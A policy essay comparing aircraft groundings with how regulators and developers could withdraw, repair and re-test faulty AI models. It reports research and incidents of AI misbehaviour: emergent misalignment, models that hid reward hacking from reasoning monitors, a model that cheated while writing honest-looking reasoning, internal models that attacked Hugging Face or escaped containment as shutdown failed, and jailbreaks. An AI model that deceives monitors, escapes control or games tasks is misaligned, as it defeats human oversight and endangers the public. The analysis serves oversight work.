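Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends that companies block known dangerous requests or restrict access within an hour, extend the block to similar requests within a day, and fix the source over the following days or weeks. The quick measures don't change the model's weights. Retraining can remove a fault from them, but it takes longer and may introduce new faults.

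### Changing the instructions

The system prompt is the easiest part to change, and new instructions can apply to every conversation at once. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce its flattery the night before it began rolling the model back. But a prompt change leaves the tendency in the weights, so a jailbreak or a long conversation may bring it back. Companies that use a model through the API usually write their own system prompts, so changing the one in ChatGPT would not protect their customers.

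A blunt instruction in the system prompt can also make good answers worse. A chatbot told not to praise users, for example, may fail to praise work that deserves it. Outsiders can ask the model the same questions before and after the change, and can read the new prompt if the operator publishes it, as xAI did with Grok's. A regulator would still need the operator's records to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

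### Filtering and rerouting requests

An operator can block a list of phrases almost immediately, but Microsoft treats such lists as a stopgap. Training a classifier to recognize a whole type of request takes longer. Anthropic had such a classifier ready for Fable 5 within 18 days of the US order.

Classifiers work best when dangerous requests look different from harmless ones. They can miss an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking steps. They also block some harmless requests, and because dangerous requests are rare, even a low error rate can affect many people. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. Out of ten million requests, it would stop 99 dangerous ones and about 50,000 harmless ones.

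An outsider checking a classifier needs two sets of requests, one of attacks and one of ordinary work in the same field. The developer should publish both the share of attacks the classifier misses and the share of ordinary requests it wrongly flags, since a developer can always lower one by letting the other rise.

The operator can send a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does with Opus 4.8. The user still gets some help, so the classifier's mistakes do less harm. This works if the danger comes from abilities that only the stronger model has. It wouldn't work for flattery, which a weaker model may share. OpenAI instead sent GPT-4o's sensitive conversations to a model it thought would handle them better. Rerouting also depends on recognizing the risky request, and switching models in the middle of a task may lower the quality of the work. Labeling each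 answer with the model that wrote it would let users and regulators see when a switch had happened.

### Removing tools and limiting use

Many models can browse the web, run code or operate other programs, and an operator can switch off any of these abilities within hours. O'Brien, Ee and Williams also suggest limiting how far a model may act without supervision, reducing how much text it can take into account, or restarting conversations after a set number of messages. OpenAI said its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Restarts might have helped with this, but they would also have erased the context that people needed for long projects.

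Removing a tool from a model leaves the model's knowledge in place. A model that can no longer run code can still write code for a user to copy and run elsewhere. Removing the tool may also break companies' products that rely on it. An outsider can easily check the change by trying to use the tool, but must try every way into the service. After X announced its restrictions, journalists could still make some of the forbidden images in the separate Grok app.

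An operator can also restrict who uses the model by blocking suspicious accounts or by admitting only approved customers, which is how Mythos 5 first came back in June. An approved list lets trusted organisations continue useful work, but it shuts out everyone else and fails if an attacker takes over an approved account.

A limit on the number of requests slows repeated attacks. If each attempt has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, cutting an attacker from 1,000 attempts a day to 100 lowers the daily chance of a successful jailbreak from 26% to 3%. The attacker could get around the limit by opening ten accounts, and the limit offers little protection if one answer is enough to do the damage. Outsiders can test the limit, but they need the company's records to judge how well the company detects people with several accounts.

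### Restoring an earlier version

A rollback can take about a day if the developer has kept the old version ready to run. It requires no new training, and people already know something about how the old version behaves.

The version restored in a rollback may have the same fault. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, though less so. O'Brien, Ee and Williams advise withdrawing several versions if it is unclear whether going back one would help. In one of their fictional scenarios, a model hacks into other copies of itself to gain computing power, and the company tests earlier models for the same tendency before replacing it with any of them. An old version may also lack safety training that the developer added later, so a rollback could bring back jailbreaks that the new version resisted.

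Customers may also depend on the new version. A law firm's software might send it documents too long for the old one, or need answers in a format that the old one often gets wrong. A customer that has fine-tuned the new version can't simply transfer the changes to a different set of weights, and may have to train again.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams want developers to agree on fallbacks with their customers in advance, especially where an interruption could endanger people. The fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. Such plans would also make a complete withdrawal less harmful, and a regulator could require them before any emergency.

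A rollback is fairly easy to verify. The developer can compute a cryptographic hash of the old weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector with access to the servers can then compare it with the hash of the weights in use. A match confirms that the old version is running, but the inspector must still test whether that version has the fault.

### Retraining, and why a narrow change can spread

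If no earlier version is suitable, the developer can train the current one further, on examples of better answers or with rewards that discourage the faulty behavior. A small fine-tuning run may take hours, but preparing the data and testing the result can take weeks or months.

A model uses the same weights for nearly everything it does, so the main risk of training it further to fix one problem is that its answers to quite different questions may also change. It has no separate section for medical advice that engineers could replace without touching the rest. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way most easily makes the desired answers more likely, even if that affects other answers.

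Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and got the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not change in this way. Wang and colleagues also cite work by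 Turner and others in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

The likely explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones, from its original training text. Training it on harmful advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona", in every misaligned model they examined.

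A developer repairing a model would not deliberately train it on bad answers, so these experiments exaggerate the risk of an ordinary fix. But the data for a fix can contain mistakes. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, though for code, it took 75%. Even harmless data sometimes had bad effects. An internal version of GPT-4o without safety training already recommended suicide to some users unprompted, and fine-tuning it on benign text written by people made this worse.

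Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which led it to give misaligned answers, then reversed the damage by training it on just 120 examples of secure code. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on good health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. This suggests that a small, well-chosen set of examples can sometimes correct a broad fault.

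However, some kinds of bad behavior had not quite returned to their original level after longer training, and the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment and may not extend to others. They had also created the fault themselves shortly before, so they knew exactly what to reverse. A developer who receives a complaint about a deployed model often doesn't know which part of its training caused the problem.

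Tests limited to the original fault could easily miss such side effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven, so a model may do well on some questions and badly on others. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their 44 questions but had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

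### Editing the model and removing knowledge

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it is answering. Wang and colleagues suppressed misalignment by subtracting the toxic persona pattern from the model's activity, and caused misalignment in a normal model by adding it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did much the same with four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Adding a single pattern produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and other interventions brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

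This method, called steering, doesn't require retraining and is quick once researchers have found the right pattern. It is not yet an obvious remedy for a commercial product. Wang and colleagues chose the strongest intervention that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, a limit far too loose for a chatbot with millions of users. An outsider would also need access to the model's internals to check that the company was applying the right intervention.

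Unlearning changes a model's weights so that it can no longer use certain knowledge, for example about making pathogens. The developer prepares a "forget set" of texts to suppress and a "retain set" of texts on which the model should stay the same. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual aim as finding the weights that maximise *F* − γ*D*, where *F* measures how badly the model predicts the forget set, *D* measures how much its answers on the retain set have changed, and γ sets the balance between them. Raising γ reduces the damage to related subjects, such as ordinary biology, but it also removes less knowledge, so some of the dangerous knowledge may remain.

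Unlearned knowledge often comes back with further training. McKinney and colleagues found that fine-tuning on various datasets weakened the effect of unlearning, even with their own improved method. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), training on a few samples related to the forgotten material was enough to recover it fully, and training on biology could also bring back knowledge of hacking. *KUDA* (2026) cites earlier studies in which forgotten knowledge returned after training on the retain set or after compressing the model by storing its weights less precisely. It concludes that existing methods tend to obscure knowledge instead of removing it.

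Researchers disagree about whether harmless training has the same effect. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recovered forgotten content after training on separate, benign data. In *Beyond Forgetting*, training on unrelated samples did not restore the forgotten content. Different methods and data may explain the conflict, so a developer can't assume either result applies to its own model.

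Newer unlearning methods resist relearning better. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), older methods are weak because they mostly alter the largest components of the model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. A method that targets smaller components allowed much less knowledge of biology and hacking to return. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resisted relearning better than several older ones, though not as well as training a new model without the forgotten data. *BLADE* (2026) was still weakened when researchers trained the model once through the data it was meant to forget.

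Most users of a hosted model can't retrain it, so these attacks matter less than for open-weight models. But some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and developers keep training models after release or compress them to save money. A routine update could therefore accidentally undo the repair. McKinney and colleagues found that a developer could often reapply the original correction with little effort after further training. An order that relied on unlearning should require a new test after every update to the weights.

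| Fix | Rough time to act | What it may miss | What it may break | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours | Jailbreaks; products with their own prompts | Good answers that a blunt rule forbids | Read the prompt and repeat the same questions |
| Safety classifier | Hours for a simple block, weeks for a trained classifier | New or disguised attacks | Harmless requests in the same field | Test attacks and ordinary work separately |
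| Weaker model | Hours or days | Requests that nobody flags; faults both models share | Quality and continuity | Label each answer with the model's name |
| Removing a tool | Hours | Users who do the last step themselves | Products that need the tool | Try every way into the service |
| Limiting users or rates | Hours or days | Several accounts; harm from one answer | Access for legitimate users | Test the limits and inspect account records |
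| Earlier version | About a day | Faults in the older version | Software built for the new version | Compare hashes, then test the old version |
| Retraining | Days to months | Cases unlike the training examples | Unrelated behavior | Run broad tests on both versions |
| Unlearning or steering | Days to months | Knowledge that later training restores | Related knowledge; coherence | Inspect the model and try to recover the knowledge |

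### When a fix hides the fault

Some repairs make a fault harder to see without making it less common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google with a penalty for getting high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the grading instead of doing the task. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

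The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. A comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning showed no similar fall in how often the model mentioned shortcuts, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the fall. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Other kinds of training pressure may have similar effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to cheat on their tasks. When the researchers added a common penalty for moving too far from the model's original behavior, the model still cheated, but it wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

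If a regulator orders a company to stop its model from discussing a dangerous plan, the company could comply and leave the regulator worse informed, because the model might still act on the plan without mentioning it. The order should concern what the model does, and testers should check its actions as well as its explanations. A classifier can also hide a fault, because the answers look safe while the model's weights are unchanged. That may be acceptable if the classifier always runs, but the fault would reappear for any customer allowed to use the model without it.

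### Should an order specify a method or a result?

EASA's A320 order could specify how to fix the aircraft, by replacing the L104 software, because the agency had already accepted L103+ as a safe alternative. But regulators will rarely know in advance which retraining method would fix a language model, and an order requiring a particular classifier might be out of date once attackers changed their technique.

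An order can instead specify a result, such as a maximum failure rate on a set of tests, and let the developer choose how to achieve it. The developer knows its model best and may find a cheaper or more effective repair than officials would. But it could also meet the target by making the model refuse every question about biology, or by training it to do well only on the tests. A sensible order would therefore limit how many harmless requests the model may refuse and keep some of the test questions secret.

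In an emergency the regulator could use both approaches. It could immediately require a simple containment measure, such as switching off internet access, which the company can do in hours and anyone can check. Restoring access should then depend on results, though the regulator could still forbid methods likely to conceal the fault, including penalizing the reasoning that monitors rely on. If the company proposed a better containment measure, the regulator could accept it, as the FAA can when an owner proposes another remedy.

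### Tests before a return to service

Testers must replay the original failure to check a fix, but one pass proves little because a model's answers vary. Microsoft advises testing a fix under varied conditions. Testers should first reproduce the failure on the faulty version, using the same prompts, tools and settings as the original report, and then run the repaired version many times under the same conditions. An order should therefore require the developer to keep a copy of the faulty version, even if nobody may use it publicly.

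Next, once the developer has finished the fix, outsiders should write and try new variants. If the old version fails 20% of them and the repaired one fails none in 300 independent attempts, the testers can be 95% confident that the repaired version fails on less than about 1% of such variants. That might be good enough for a chatbot that is too blunt with some users, but not for one that can help someone make a pathogen.

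Testers should also check behavior that the fix was not meant to change, including harmless work in the same field and unrelated questions about health, law or personal crises. The best reason is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. If the fix is a classifier, testers should try the model with and without it, so that the regulator knows how much of the system's safety depends on it. If the developer has used unlearning, testers should check whether a short period of training brings the knowledge back.

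O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend involving outside auditors and setting extremely strict standards for models that have proved capable of causing a catastrophe. They also point out that contracts guaranteeing customers a minimum level of service could push a company to restore a model too soon. Developers could avoid this by writing an exception for safety suspensions into the contracts.

For less dangerous faults, the regulator could let the developer restore the model to a small share of users first and extend access if no new problem appears. Microsoft recommends that companies monitor the system after each stage of a repair and set the criteria for ending each monitoring period in advance. These might include a minimum number of relevant conversations as well as a number of days, because a week without problems is weak evidence if few users have asked the kind of question that exposed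 the fault.

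## Where grounding aircraft and withdrawing AI models differ

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers, and the design may then fly for decades with few changes. An AI company may revise a model every few weeks, and people use it for purposes nobody planned. Some differences between aircraft and models only require a regulator to write its orders differently, but others can make an order useless.

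### The main differences

EASA could name the L104 software in its A320 directive because that version stayed the same while airlines removed it. A developer that has to withdraw one version of a model can release another with the same fault, so an order against a model should describe the fault and cover every version that has it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that "a model" is hard to regulate. He thinks weights may eventually change daily or hourly and differ for every user. A fault in one user's copy would then be weak evidence of a fault in anyone else's, and the regulator would have to examine how the company trains and updates its models instead. Developers can still identify the versions of today's hosted models, so regulators don't face this problem yet.

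Short product lives also make a suspension more expensive. Ball writes that developers recover a significant part of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, Fable 5's 18 days offline would take up about 15% of it. For an aircraft that flies for 25 years, 18 days is 0.2% of its working life. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, far longer than a model usually stays ahead of its rivals.

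Most airworthiness directives deal with accidental faults, such as cracks. Jailbreaks are different because people who want a model's help with an attack look for ways around each repair, so a regulator can't insist on a permanent fix before it lets the model return. Aviation has faced deliberate misuse too, though outside the airworthiness system. On 11 September 2001, after hijackers had used airliners as weapons, the FAA ordered all civil aircraft in American airspace to land. Airlines began flying again two days later under stricter security, although nobody could guarantee that it would prevent every hijacking. It would also be reasonable to suspend a model with a serious jailbreak briefly, then return it to service with better but imperfect protection.

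A regulator can roughly estimate the disruption from grounding an aircraft type by looking at the flights it would cancel. The disruption from an order against a general-purpose AI model is harder to predict, because nobody has a complete list of what people use the model for. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that if developers can't predict or eliminate their models' hallucinations, a government program can hardly certify a model as safe. This is a good argument against such certificates, but it matters less for an order to fix or remove a model, because the regulator is acting on one known fault and doesn't have to vouch for everything else. The variety of uses can also make an order less disruptive, since the operator can often block one use and leave the rest.

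Every airliner has a registered operator that the regulator can contact, whereas the company hosting an AI model may know only a user's email address. This rarely prevents a shutdown, because the company can cut off access without identifying users, but it makes warnings and exemptions harder. A regulator that wanted to warn hospitals about a model would have no list of the hospitals using it, and the developer might not have one either if the hospitals used the model through another company's software. A recall is largely ineffective if users have downloaded the model's weights.

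When airlines ground one type of aircraft, passengers can fly on another that doesn't have the fault, but someone planning a cyberattack will switch from a withdrawn AI model to whichever one still helps. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, cites tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. Krikorian accepts that rivals may not equal Mythos and that a ban can gain time. If rivals do have the same dangerous ability, an order would have to cover all of them, as an aviation directive can cover an engine or part that several manufacturers use. It would still miss models from countries where the regulator has no power.

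### Models that keep running inside the company

A grounded aircraft can't crash, but a model withdrawn from the market may still be running inside the company that made it. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but didn't restrict its American employees. That is consistent with a fear of foreign access, but it would make little sense if the danger came from the models' own behavior.

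Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 involved models that had no customers. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had not yet released the model that attacked Hugging Face in July, so a ban on selling it would have changed nothing. OpenAI responded by pausing model testing for two weeks and keeping some of its largest planned training runs on hold (Reuters, *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

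The new precautions did not prevent another internal model from getting out of a restricted environment on 20 September and contacting an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. After a person acknowledged the alert, the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluations, and stopped running its most capable models with tools.

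Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that policies focused on release miss some of the most serious risks, which may come from models that companies use internally. The FRONTIER bill's emergency power would cover internal use. A second House bill would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order developers to take emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would also require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. After the September failure, it would be sensible to require regular tests of that ability as well.

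Engineers have to run a faulty model to reproduce the fault and test a repair, so a complete ban on internal use would go too far. An order withdrawing a model could allow repair work in an isolated environment, much as a grounded aircraft may fly to a repair facility, and forbid other internal uses, such as writing the company's code or helping to train the model's successor. Anyone can see that an aircraft is parked, but officials would need inspectors or access to the company's records to know whether a model was running.

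### What is easier with a hosted model

Mechanics had to visit cockpits around the world to fix the A320s, whereas Anthropic disabled two models for every user in less than five hours. An airline seldom has a spare fleet to replace a grounded one, but Anthropic kept all its other models online, so customers could still use an older one.

Usage records also give investigators more evidence. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and stop attacks, and admits that the policy has "real costs" for its relationship with customers. A regulator could ask the company to search the data for anyone who has already used a dangerous technique, which might show within days whether an order was urgent. The regulator should also tell the company to keep relevant records beyond 30 days, and ask for findings instead of private conversations wherever possible.

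A model is so easy to switch off and on again that officials may be tempted to do so too readily, and may underestimate the harm to people who lose access without warning.

### Defenders and allies cut off in June 2026

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the open letter against the June order. Axios reported on 16 June that nearly 150 security leaders had signed it. They argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Stamos also worried that American companies would conclude their models must not do defensive security research.

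Krikorian gives some idea of what defenders stood to lose. Mozilla's Firefox team used Mythos Preview to find 271 bugs that it fixed in a single release. By late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but only 97 (6%) had patches. With such a backlog, a few weeks without new discoveries may have mattered less than the Firefox figure suggests. Krikorian says the shortage is of people who can sort through the reports and write fixes. These figures also come from an earlier model that the order did not name. Still, defenders had good reason to want the newer model, particularly if it could also help with the fixes.

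The European Commission lost access to Anthropic's latest models soon after gaining it. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the US government's aim, because it cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence.

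Most foreign businesses probably faced little immediate disruption, because Fable 5 had been public for three days and few can have come to depend on it. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* suggests that British and European companies already using it had to return to earlier models. Politicians were more worried about another such order. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight", as Just Security reported. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that the United States had a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was willing to use it. By August the British government was assessing the economic and security risks of losing access to leading models, according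 to a Financial Times report summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) compares access to frontier AI with access to satellite navigation. Europe funded Galileo and China built BeiDou because the United States could deny them access to GPS. If allies turn to other AI models for the same reason, American safety orders will protect fewer people, because they only work on models that American companies control.

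### NSPM-11 and military users

A week before the order, the United States had tried to protect its own armed forces from this kind of loss. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Just Security points out that the US government then compelled Anthropic to do to allied governments what the memorandum says no vendor should be able to do to the United States.

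The military has good reason to want this protection, since losing a system during an operation could lead to deaths. But if a vendor discovered that a model in military use sometimes ignored its instructions, a strict reading of the memorandum would not allow the vendor to disable the model, however dangerous the fault. The published text contains no procedure for deciding whether to suspend a model in that situation.

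Aviation deals with this by making armed forces responsible for the safety of their own aircraft, which they can ground without the FAA. For AI, the vendor could be required to report a serious fault to the agency immediately, and a named official could be required to decide within a fixed time whether to keep using the model. Contracts could also let the vendor act alone if the model was causing harm outside the military's operations and nobody responded.

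The memorandum also requires agencies to change their purchasing rules so that they can quickly adopt leading models from several vendors. A hospital or bank could copy this precaution more easily than the other one, and practise switching between models.

### Notice, exemptions and fallbacks

Several measures could have reduced the harm in June, but each has a weakness.

| Measure | Possible benefit | Weakness |
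|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Customers can finish urgent work and move to another model | Attackers get the same notice |
| Exemptions for named organisations | Defenders keep the model they are using to repair software | Small software projects may not be on the list |
| An older model | Most ordinary work can continue | It may lack the abilities that defenders need |
| Agreements between governments | Allies have a promise of access | A government may break its promise in a crisis |
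| Copies on customers' own servers | A foreign government can't switch them off | The developer can't switch them off for safety either |

How much notice a company should give depends on the danger. It could reasonably give users weeks to leave a model that flatters them too much, if it protected people in crisis in the meantime. If the problem were a serious jailbreak, it could block requests related to hacking at once and give notice before shutting off anything else.

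Exemptions would have been easiest for Mythos 5. The Commerce Department exempted the organisations it trusted after two weeks, but it could have done so on the first day. It could also have exempted allied governments then, which would have answered much of Toner's criticism.

The Surrey white paper recommends that Britain run frontier models locally and negotiate access guarantees with other governments, because a commercial contract offers too little protection. But the developer would lose the ability to fix or disable every copy at once, which is the main advantage of hosted models. Licences could partly restore that ability by requiring each customer to disable its copy if its own country's regulator agreed that the model was dangerous. Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which the country that registers an aircraft enforces directives from the country where it was designed.

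Open-weight models are another possible fallback. But the white paper warns that if the US government restricted Chinese open models and persuaded its allies to do the same, it could end up controlling both the allies' main supply of models and their fallback.

### The institutions behind a grounding

An aviation regulator needs engineers who can challenge a manufacturer's evidence. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional in June that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had frontier AI experience. Officials had fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and much of CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order. Leicht and Phillips-Robins found that neither the government nor private evaluators were ready to test models at scale before release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), most of what OpenAI's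 proposed rules would need, including measurement methods and assessors, does not yet exist.

Ball proposes that the government license private auditors, who could pay higher salaries and buy computing power faster than an agency can. They would check whether AI companies followed their own safety plans and how they used models internally. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, and he concedes that the plan can legitimately be criticized for checking companies against their own rules. The FAA also delegates some certification work to manufacturers' employees, and after the 737 MAX crashes a House committee found that the FAA had supervised Boeing badly. Private experts could help gather evidence, but an official answerable to the public should decide whether to issue an order.

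Accident investigation is separate from regulation in American aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board can't ground an aircraft, but it can criticise the FAA as well as the manufacturer. By law, no more than three of its five members may belong to the same political party. AI has no equivalent board, so the public must rely largely on companies' accounts of their own incidents. An independent investigator with access to the calls, emails and test results might have settled which account of the June order was right.

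Countries that normally adopt a foreign regulator's directives can also act before it does. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the FAA did, and the EU one day before. This gives passengers some protection if the home regulator is slow or too close to the manufacturer. With AI, other countries can't sensibly adopt an order to restrict a model if they can't read the reasons for it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the EU's published powers to examine models with the classified threshold in Trump's executive order. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, writes that the administration had still not published its newer framework in October, and that it was unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

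Amodei wants democracies to agree on compatible standards and learn from one another's tests. Ball thinks foreign governments would trust private auditors more readily than American officials, whose policies change with each administration. Both ideas would help, but governments would also need a secure way to share details of a jailbreak without publishing them.

Secrecy also makes political favouritism harder to detect. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that good relations with the administration may matter at least as much as safety when it reviews models. RUSI argues that companies are easier to pressure without a common standard because each has to negotiate alone. Aviation directives offer some protection because they name a fault and apply to every product that has it. An official who wanted to punish one manufacturer would have to describe a fault that engineers elsewhere could check.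 Krikorian asks for similar safeguards in AI: a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check.

### The debate over the aviation model

Amodei defends the aviation model but concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Anthropic has had this difficulty with its own safety policy. He warns that a company following a fixed list of requirements could easily put 95% of its effort into things that turn out to matter little, and still miss some of the biggest risks. This is a problem for approval before release, because officials have to guess what might go wrong. Airworthiness directives depend less on foresight, because regulators issue them after someone has found a fault.

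Sacks calls Amodei's approach "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicts long queues of models waiting for approval and an advantage for China, which would not adopt the same limits. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already has some stricter AI laws than the United States. The restaurant comparison is weak because few businesses could afford to train a frontier model even without regulation. But Sacks's complaint about queues applies only to approval before release, not to a power to act on faults in models already in use.

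Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, favours "permissionless innovation". He thinks companies should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses, according to R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*. Just Security reports that he called the June order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". His principle would allow some orders like airworthiness directives, since a reproducible fault that could soon cause serious harm is a concrete threat. Laws against abusers are not enough when the abuser is anonymous or in a country that won't extradite them. His objection to the June order is stronger, but it concerns arbitrary power, which published findings and court review would limit.

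Ball agrees that the risks are real and that the government must act. He mainly objects to regulating each model instead of the company. Aviation regulators do both. An airline needs an operating certificate, and a regulator can still ground one of its aircraft types. Regular audits of an AI company would catch problems in internal use and training that an order against one model would miss. But audits would not remove a dangerous model from public use, so a regulator would need both powers.

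The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies while diverting money from better cyber defence. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The objection is a strong argument against long restrictions. Defenders would need money, staff and probably access to the suspended model to make good use of even a short one.

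Other critics could fairly call the aviation approach too weak. Aviation became safer partly by learning from crashes, and even the worst crash kills a limited number of people. A pathogen designed with an AI model's help could kill far more, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not stop the pathogen from spreading. Amodei, who is open to stricter rules later, writes that severe biological risks may be harder to manage than hacking because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

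The comparison with aircraft groundings fails for any danger that nobody could detect or contain before it caused a catastrophe. It also fails when the regulator can't reach the copies of a model, or when attackers have an equally capable model elsewhere. Frequent updates, unknown users and imperfect fixes are less fundamental problems, which a regulator can handle with broader descriptions of the fault, orders that expire sooner and repeated tests. For the most dangerous abilities, governments would have to require testing and containment before a company releases a model, and in some cases before it finishes training one.
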